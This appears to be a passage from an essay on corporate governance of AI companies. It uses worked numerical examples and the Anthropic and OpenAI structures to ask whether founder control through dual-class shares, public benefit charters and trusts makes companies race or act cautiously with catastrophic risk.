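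| | Founder's estimate | Investors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 30% | 10% |
| Expected prize | 300 | 100 |
| Cost of racing | −200 | −200 |
| Gain or loss to shareholders | +100 | −100 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | −500 | −500 |
| Total | −400 | −600 |

The founder wants to race and the investors don't. Under Goshen and Hamdani's rules, an insulated founder can race anyway. But the race loses $400 billion in total even if she is right. The expected gain to shareholders would exceed the harm to everyone else only if she put her chance of winning above 70%.

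Requiring a founder to own more of the company would not solve this problem. A large stake discourages insincere founders, but a sincere founder with a 42% stake expects to gain $42 billion from the race. She bears none of the $500 billion in expected harm, whatever her stake.

The total could be higher or lower. If victory would also give customers $1,500 billion of benefits beyond what they paid for, a 30% chance of it would add $450 billion and make the race worth $50 billion overall. But if a rival would have won the same prize and served the same customers without her, her company would have spent $200 billion mostly to move the prize from one group of shareholders to another. Either way, she would have the right to race under Goshen and Hamdani's rules, because her own shareholders' expected gain would still be $100 billion.

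### Whether insulation favours optimists

The more a founder's hopes exceed her investors' estimates, the more control is worth to her. This seems to imply that founders who obtain control will tend to be too optimistic, although Goshen and Hamdani don't draw this conclusion.

Suppose five founders could each enter a race like the one above. Each has a 15% chance of winning, so racing would lose shareholders $50 billion on average, and investors estimate this correctly. The founders estimate their own chances at 3%, 9%, 15%, 21% and 27%. These estimates are right on average, but only the two most optimistic founders would race against their investors' wishes. If each founder owns 20% of her company, control is worth $2 billion to the founder who estimates 21% and $14 billion to the one who estimates 27%. It is worth nothing to the other three, who agree with their investors that they should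 not race. Only the two founders who overestimate their chances would therefore pay for insulation.

This result depends on investors being right. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian complain that critics of unequal votes ignore the outsized impact of exceptional individuals. If the founder at 27% knew something that investors didn't, she would have a good reason to value control. Founders who insist on control probably include some who are unusually well informed and some who are unusually overconfident, and investors would struggle to tell them apart. A cautious founder may also value control because she overestimates a danger. But someone who thinks AI companies are likely to fail or cause a catastrophe has less reason to start one, so optimists may be more common among AI founders.

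The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action alone, all want what is best for everyone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether the action is good. A harmful action will still happen if just one of them overestimates its value enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people who can act grows.

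Suppose five AI companies could each start a race that would be bad for everyone, and each founder has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each founder also needed the consent of investors who had their own independent 20% chance of making the same mistake, each company would have a 4% chance of starting, and the chance of a race would fall to about 18%. If the investors decided alone, it would return to 67%. The risk falls when two separate judgments have to agree, and it would fall less if founders and investors tended to make the same mistakes.

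The comparison with the unilateralist's curse also understates the problem with racing founders. In the curse, people who correctly estimated the action's value would not take it. But the founder in the $200 billion example can be right about her chance of winning and still start a race that does more harm than good, because she needs to consider only the return to shareholders.

### Racing to make AI safer

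A founder might say that she has considered the danger and is racing because of it. She may think that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is safer for her company to build it first than for a careless rival to.

Suppose she believes that the chance of an accident is 8% if she stays out and 5% if she races. Her entry then reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $300 billion. Together with the $100 billion that she expects shareholders to gain, this makes her entry worth $400 billion. A critic might accept her chance of winning but think that her entry would make every company hurry, and that the risk would be only 2% without her. In that case her entry would increase the expected harm by $300 billion, for a net loss of $200 billion.

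Their disagreement about the accident is factual, but Goshen and Hamdani's theory cannot help settle it, because the disagreement is about what happens to outsiders. The question is also as hard to test as a cautious founder's estimate of the risk, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

The founder's belief about safety does not affect whether she has an idiosyncratic vision as long as she expects shareholders to gain. If she put her chance of winning at 15%, she would expect racing to cost them $50 billion. She might still race to keep the technology out of a rival's hands, but then she would not have an idiosyncratic vision, however good her reasons, and the same is true of a cautious founder who gives up profit to protect outsiders.

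Financial and moral claims are hard to separate in practice. In one sentence of its filing, SpaceX promised investors both "an era of unprecedented economic expansion" and a contribution to "the safeguards of humanity's future against existential risk". The main danger it described was that humanity lives on only one planet. Investors who doubt the promise of growth can pay less for the shares, but the share price doesn't test the promise to protect humanity in the same way. A founder who expects to profit from racing loses nothing by adding that second promise.

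### Leaving the harm to regulators

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply to the $200 billion example that Goshen and Hamdani were explaining the bargain between a founder and her investors, and did not propose to let anyone harm outsiders. Their benchmark for a founder's freedom is a sole owner, who must obey safety laws and pay for the damage she causes like anyone else. On this view, corporate law should determine who runs the company, and regulation and liability should determine what the company may do to other people. Delaware law already works much this way, if Jeffrey Gordon is right in his CLS Blue Sky Blog article that Delaware courts won't force a board to reduce harm to outsiders.

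The reply works well if the rules are good. Suppose a regulator required safety work that cost $50 billion and reduced the chance of an accident from 5% to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall to $20 billion, and the founder would expect shareholders to gain $50 billion after paying for the safety work. By her estimate, the race would be worth $30 billion overall. She and her investors would still disagree about her chance of winning, but a bargain over control can reasonably settle that kind of dispute.

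Liability alone would be less effective, because a company can pay only what it has. Suppose the company is worth $600 billion before the race and has to pay for any accident it causes. The founder estimates that it will be worth an average of $700 billion after the race if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. With a 95% chance of avoiding an accident, racing gives shareholders an expected $665 billion, $65 billion more than staying out. If an accident-free race still added $100 billion, the threat of bankruptcy would deter her only if the company was worth more than $1,900 billion before the race. Victims may also be unable to prove which company's system harmed them.

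Some rules already affect AI companies. SpaceX told investors that AI laws in the European Union, California and New York could raise its costs and delay or halt new systems. The defenders' reply depends on rules having such effects, since a rule that cost racing companies nothing would probably not slow them. But SpaceX also said that the laws are changing and their meaning is uncertain, so a founder cannot be sure what they will require by the time she finishes a model. A rule can also be expensive without preventing the most serious accidents.

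The reply depends on companies not shaping the rules themselves. Musk has served as a senior adviser to the US president, according to SpaceX's filing. A founder with such access may be able to weaken or delay rules that would restrain him, and a founder whom nobody can remove has longer to build that influence. Corporate law also helps to enforce other laws, because shareholders sometimes sue directors for letting a company break them. Under SpaceX's 3% requirement, very few shareholders can do so.

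The comparison with a sole owner is also weak because hardly anyone could pay $200 billion to enter a race alone. A founder who can raise the money from the public without giving up control can race on a much larger scale than she could afford herself, so her bargain with investors affects how much harm she can do. A legal rule that makes this bargain easier will increase the risk to outsiders where regulation is weak, even if the founder and investors are both content with the bargain.

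### Investors who also want to race

Shareholders might seem able to restrain a racing founder if regulators can't. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), a brief for investors, argues that AI is too important to leave to a few "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. It blames the lack of investor oversight at social media companies for real-world harm and poor financial results, and it urges investors to demand better terms before AI companies list.

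This argument works best when harm to the public also harms shareholders, as Open MIC believes it did in social media. In the $200 billion example, the investors would stop the race only because they doubt that the company will win. If they put its chance at 25% instead of 10%, they would expect to gain $50 billion and vote to race. At those odds, the expected total loss, including harm to outsiders, would still be $450 billion.

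Investors have shown some enthusiasm for AI spending. Meta's shares rose 5% after its third-quarter results, according to Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026), even though capital spending had nearly doubled. Revenue had also beaten expectations, so the rise doesn't prove that shareholders wanted the extra spending, but it gives little sign that Zuckerberg's votes were holding back a shareholder revolt. Buyers of SpaceX's shares also knew that part of their money would go to AI, though many may have invested for the rockets or satellites.

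In an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Dhruv Aggarwal and Ofer Eldar warn that a founder may expose a company to excessive risk by pursuing a costly and fanciful vision that increases her personal impact. They have a similar worry about hedge funds, whose managers have strong incentives to take large risks because they receive a share of the profits they make for their investors. A hedge fund that gained influence over an AI company might push it to race harder.

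Investors who own shares in several AI companies have more reason to object. If one of those companies would otherwise win the $1,000 billion prize, another's entry into the race may cost them $200 billion for no gain. They also lose money if an accident hurts their other investments. Equal votes would let these investors slow the race, but only if they were willing to vote against a plan that might raise the price of the company's own shares and held more votes than the shareholders who wanted to win.

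## Other grounds for insulating a cautious founder

The founder who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% would delay her product for a year, although she expects this to cost shareholders $10 billion. If a catastrophe would do $300 billion of damage to outsiders, the delay spares them $30 billion on average. Goshen and Hamdani's theory doesn't justify protecting this choice, because she does not expect it to raise returns. But investors may have agreed to a public purpose when they bought their shares, they may care about more than money, and the law may let a controller reduce harm even where it doesn't require her to.

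### Consent to a public purpose

Goshen and Hamdani rest much of their case on investors' consent, and investors can consent to a public purpose as well as to a business strategy. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-four chance that a founder will someday hold back a product, costing shareholders $18 billion. They will value her company at $4.5 billion less when it lists. The existing owners, including the founder, bear that loss. If she later holds back a product, the new investors have little to complain about, because the price they paid allowed for it.

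Anthropic is the largest test of this argument so far. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to benefit humanity in the long run through the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this commitment could lead some investors to discount the shares.

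Anthropic described five classes of common stock in its prospectus, and the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
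| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |

When Anthropic (2026) completed its listing on November 20, investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that the company had warned them that their votes would generally not change the result of any shareholder decision. The investors therefore had notice of the founders' control.

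It is harder to say what purpose they agreed to. One investor might take "responsible development" to mean holding back dangerous models, and another might take it to mean building them before a less careful rival does. The phrase also puts no limit on how much profit the company may give up. Investors could easily price the roughly 5% of its shares that Anthropic had put into a fund for public benefit, which were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, but they could not price the revenue that the founders might forgo in a future emergency. If Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, investors may have priced in less caution than they will get.

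Founders could reply that investors in ordinary dual-class companies consent to something even vaguer. People who bought Facebook shares accepted Mark Zuckerberg's control without any statement of what he might sacrifice profits for. But consent to a purpose is a reason to have somebody pursue it, and the founders may not be the best people to do so, since the Class F share doesn't require them to use it for caution.

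### What the founders have at stake

The seven co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Judging by the size of the public benefit fund, they hold about 10% of the company together, so their share of the votes exceeds their share of the cash-flow rights by about 40 percentage points. Each has promised to give away 80% of this equity. If they all did so immediately, they would own about 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote, which new share sales cannot dilute.

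Goshen and Hamdani's preference for large stakes counts against this arrangement, but a large stake has a drawback for a founder who wants to protect outsiders. The founder at 10% loses $2 billion by waiting if she owns 20% of her company, but only $200 million if she owns 2%. A small stake therefore makes it easier for her to act on her concern for other people, but also easier to use caution as an excuse for bad management. Even if she has promised to donate her shares, she may still want them to rise in value so that she has more to give.

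### What directors must balance, and who can sue

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, a form created in 2013, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's specific public benefit. The statute doesn't set weights for these interests, so two directors can vote differently and both say they balanced them. Suppose launching would earn shareholders another $10 billion and do $30 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A director who counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as 50 cents will vote to wait, while one who counts it as 25 cents will vote to launch.

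A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A private company had raised money on terms that would raise two investors' holdings from about 25% of its shares to nearly 85%, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when they sell control, and dismissed the lawsuit.

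He relied on a provision that protects directors whose balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail that test. The provision would protect a board that delayed a dangerous product as well as one that launched it after reading the safety reports and concluding that the benefits outweighed the risks.

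Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, Delaware's statute requires the plaintiffs to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so about 24,000 Anthropic shares would have been enough at the offering price. People harmed by the company's products cannot sue over it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars therefore doubt that the law can hold directors to account if they sacrifice outsiders for profit. Shareholders are more likely to sue over a delay that cost them money than over a launch that endangered other people.

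The public benefit corporation is still useful to a cautious founder when somebody wants to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him as an owner. In a public benefit corporation, the directors could have considered what Musk would do with the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Gadinis as saying that such a charter is meant to avoid this situation.

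### Vision and public purpose in what investors heard

Anthropic gave investors both kinds of reason to trust its founders. In their letter, the founders said the company had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Their reason was the public purpose if they expected the delay to lower returns even in the long run, but a vision if they expected it to win customers' trust and eventually more revenue.

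Gadinis (2026) leans towards the commercial explanation. He points out that Anthropic's biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability, and he describes its shares as a bet on the promise of predictability. A letter about sacrifice also appeals to such customers, so it is weak evidence that the founders expected to lose money.

Other parts of the plan look like a vision of winning and would suit a founder who is racing competitors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only together with the rest of the industry.

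The trust rests more clearly on public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit when its decisions had consequences far outside the company. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so higher returns cannot be their motive. The Class F share is harder to classify. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that insulation would serve a commercial plan and a public purpose equally well.

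### Who could stop Anthropic's founders

If the founders changed course and wanted to launch a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, public shareholders could not outvote the founders. The trustees could respond through the board, but their power there is less secure than their right to elect most of the directors suggests.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the board's seven directors. According to Ortutay's more exact account, the trust alone elects three directors, and shareholders elect another three by a vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors to choose nominees, but Nasdaq exempts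 companies that have a controller, such as Anthropic.

If the founders' three directors favoured a launch and the trust's three opposed it, the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not replace a seventh director who sided with the founders unless the founders' committee agreed. The founders could not install an ally on their own, because the trust nominates the seventh director.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shortly before the listing the trust elected four directors, common shareholders two and preferred shareholders one. The new arrangement therefore appears to have strengthened the founders against the trust and the investors.

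The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes one exception: both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems make the danger unavoidable. The trustees can therefore veto a report that relies so heavily on this argument, which a founder might use to justify racing for safety's sake. But this rule is a company policy, which Anthropic can change more easily than its charter.

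OpenAI gives its outside overseers more direct power. Stokel-Walker reports that its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and that the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which may make them slow to use that power.

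The seven co-founders may also restrain one another. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Four founders must therefore agree before the group can impose a decision, whereas Zuckerberg can act alone at Meta. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, an event-based sunset with no fixed end date and no minimum stake.

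After that, the trust would be the strongest body in the company, because its own share never expires. Its four current trustees include former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Someone would also have to make the trustees do their job. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The Class A shares held by the co-founders and sold in the listing alone total about 2.8 billion, so a 10% holding would have cost at least $23 billion at the offering price. The founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, are therefore best placed to enforce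 the agreement.

Before the agreement was public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a different worry, that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees support them.

### Costs to investors

Some critics think guardians like these are too strong. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk* summarises a paper by Fried and Reiter about people who can sacrifice investors' money to a mission without being accountable to the investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the firm's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel.

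Unilever's shares soon lost almost $10 billion in value, although other news may have contributed. More than 30 US states had laws against such boycotts, and several sold their Unilever investments. The directors had cost investors money, and they got the opposite of what they wanted when Unilever settled a lawsuit in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to the Israeli business.

Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic's trust as less dangerous to investors because it came with a "kill switch". Under the terms before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) also reports. The switch protects investors from reckless trustees, but investors could also use it to remove careful trustees whose caution becomes expensive.

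A defender of the trust can reply that a public purpose is supposed to cost shareholders something. If it never did, directors who cared only about profit would make the same decisions. Investors also knew about the arrangement when they bought. But neither reply justifies a sacrifice that achieves nothing. An AI company that delays its product may lose $10 billion of expected value to a rival that launches an equally dangerous one, just as the ice cream stayed on sale in Israel. The case for insulating a cautious founder therefore depends on whether her caution reduces the total risk.

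### Shareholders who want more than money

Hart and Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve everything their shareholders care about. If they are right, a founder who protects outsiders may be giving shareholders what they want.

The usual reply, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, is that a company should earn as much as it can and let shareholders spend the money on good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if the harm can be undone separately from the business that causes it. Not burning coal costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. Similarly, if a launch earned shareholders an extra $10 billion but caused a catastrophe, they could not use the money to reverse it. Their argument supports holding back a dangerous model more strongly than it supports Anthropic's public benefit fund, since shareholders could make charitable gifts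 themselves.

Their point about small shareholders who sell to a harmful buyer also shows why a founder might need insulation even if most shareholders agree with her. A shareholder who owns one hundred-millionth of the company in the example would earn $100 from the launch, which would do $30 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If her vote decided the matter, she would probably give up the $100. But suppose a buyer who plans to launch offers her $100 more than her shares are worth. Her sale alone will hardly affect whether the takeover succeeds, so she may as well accept. If everyone reasons this way, the buyer gets the company, even though every shareholder would have voted to wait.

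Hart and Zingales call a company's loss of its social commitments "amoral drift". Boards abandon costly principles because they fear a takeover, or because they wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profits. Hart and Zingales list several defences open to a founder, including unequal voting rights, charter provisions that commit the company to clean conduct, and boards like those of charitable foundations.

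This argument for a founder's control depends on what shareholders want, but her control means she doesn't have to ask them. She could use her votes to refuse the buyer and then let the other shareholders decide whether to launch. If they chose to wait, her insulation would have served their welfare, but if they chose to launch and she overruled them, she would need another justification. She might say that most of the votes belong to fund managers, who don't know what their clients think about AI. That is a good reason to distrust the vote, but it doesn't show that the clients agree with her.

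### Pressure that votes cannot stop

Commercial pressure can come from sources other than takeovers and shareholder votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have protected themselves against ordinary shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology suppliers who stand to gain from the company's profits.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Altiorem attributes the dismissal to safety concerns, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The episode is therefore better evidence of what employees and investors can do to a board than of how they respond to a warning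 about safety.

Anthropic's founders could face similar pressure. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It can withhold that money even though its Class N shares carry almost no votes. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic could survive a short delay much more easily than a long one. Sharma recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, so that they know whether they can afford to stop.

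Competitors add to the pressure. Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy scholar whom Ortutay interviewed, asks whether American companies will relax their safeguards when Chinese models will answer almost anything. She thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

The founders' votes do not solve any of this, but they do prevent shareholders from making it worse. Employees may sometimes push for caution instead. People who joined Anthropic because of its stated purpose might threaten to leave if it launched a product recklessly, and the same scarcity of talent would make that threat effective. A listed company must also disclose more than a private one. Gadinis expects investors' questions to make Anthropic more open, which could do as much to hold it to its purpose as its formal structure does.

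### Permission to reduce harm

Jeffrey Gordon, in a 2024 article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, holds that Delaware boards are allowed, but not required, to reduce harm to outsiders. This view offers a more modest defence of insulating a cautious founder. If a controlling family may turn down a good offer because it enjoys being in charge, it would be strange to forbid a founder from turning one down to prevent a disaster.

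The judge in *Drakes Landing* took a narrower view of what directors of ordinary companies may do. Gadinis quotes his statement that they must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". The remark did not settle the question, because the case concerned a public benefit corporation, but it gives a cautious founder another reason to choose that legal form.

A founder's freedom to reduce harm is a poor reason to insulate her, because the same discretion lets another founder ignore the harm. Gordon also makes the board's freedom to decide which harms to address depend on shareholders' acquiescence. Shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out, which is why he insists that the law must protect the integrity of shareholder voting. A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't need anyone's acquiescence, so she can use that freedom without the check that he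 thinks makes it legitimate.

A company's charter can require caution that the law only permits. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster explained that Delaware could not impose strict duties to outsiders, because companies that objected would incorporate in another state, but that shareholders could write such duties into a company's charter. A founder who wanted the company to stay cautious after she left could propose a charter rule against releasing a model until outside experts have tested it. Because the rule would bind both her and her successors, it would protect outsiders better than her continued control would.

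### When diversified investors are more cautious

A founder usually has most of her fortune in one company, while many of her investors own shares across the whole market. In 2014 John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon pointed out this difference at large banks. If a bank takes risks that raise its own share price but may cause a financial crisis, its diversified shareholders can lose more on their other investments than they gain on the bank. Executives whose wealth is tied to the bank's shares don't bear that loss.

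The same reasoning applies to the AI company that can earn $100 billion by launching now or $80 billion by waiting. Let *D* be the damage, in billions of dollars, that a catastrophe would do to other listed companies. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company should want to wait if 80 exceeds 100(1 − *p*) − *pD*, that is, if *p* exceeds 20/(100 + *D*). The table shows the lowest risk at which different people would wait if a catastrophe would do $300 billion of total damage to outsiders.

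| Part of the damage that falls on other listed companies | Founder who cares only about her shares | Fully diversified investor | Someone who counts all losses equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $290 billion | 20% | 5.1% | 5% |
| $150 billion | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 18.2% | 5% |

If the true risk is 10% and at least half the damage falls on other companies, diversified investors would want to wait, but the self-interested founder would launch. Insulating her would then make the company more dangerous. This is an argument for giving the votes to investors, and it doesn't assume that they are altruistic.

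In the bottom row, most of the damage falls on things that nobody owns shares in, such as the lives and health of people with no investments, or the working of governments. Diversified investors are almost as willing to launch as the founder. Only somebody who cares about outsiders for their own sake would delay the launch at a risk of 10%. A founder with that concern would protect outsiders better than her investors would, since their portfolios give them no reason to share it.

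Diversified investors also gain when AI benefits other companies. Suppose an immediate launch would add $30 billion to those companies' value if nothing went wrong. In the middle row, diversified investors would then prefer to wait once the risk reached about 18%, instead of 8%. Gordon notes that such investors already encourage individual companies to take more risk, because the failure of one company barely affects a large portfolio. A founder whose wealth is all in the company may be more careful about accidents that would ruin only her own firm.

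Investors' other holdings can make them cautious only if they also recognise the danger. If they put *p* at 2%, they will want to launch in every row of the table. If we ignore the benefits to other companies, they would prefer to wait only if a catastrophe would cost those companies more than $900 billion. Many people who fear advanced AI expect far worse than that, but investors who share their fear could not make Anthropic slow down unless its founders failed to agree among themselves, because only then would the investors' votes decide the matter.
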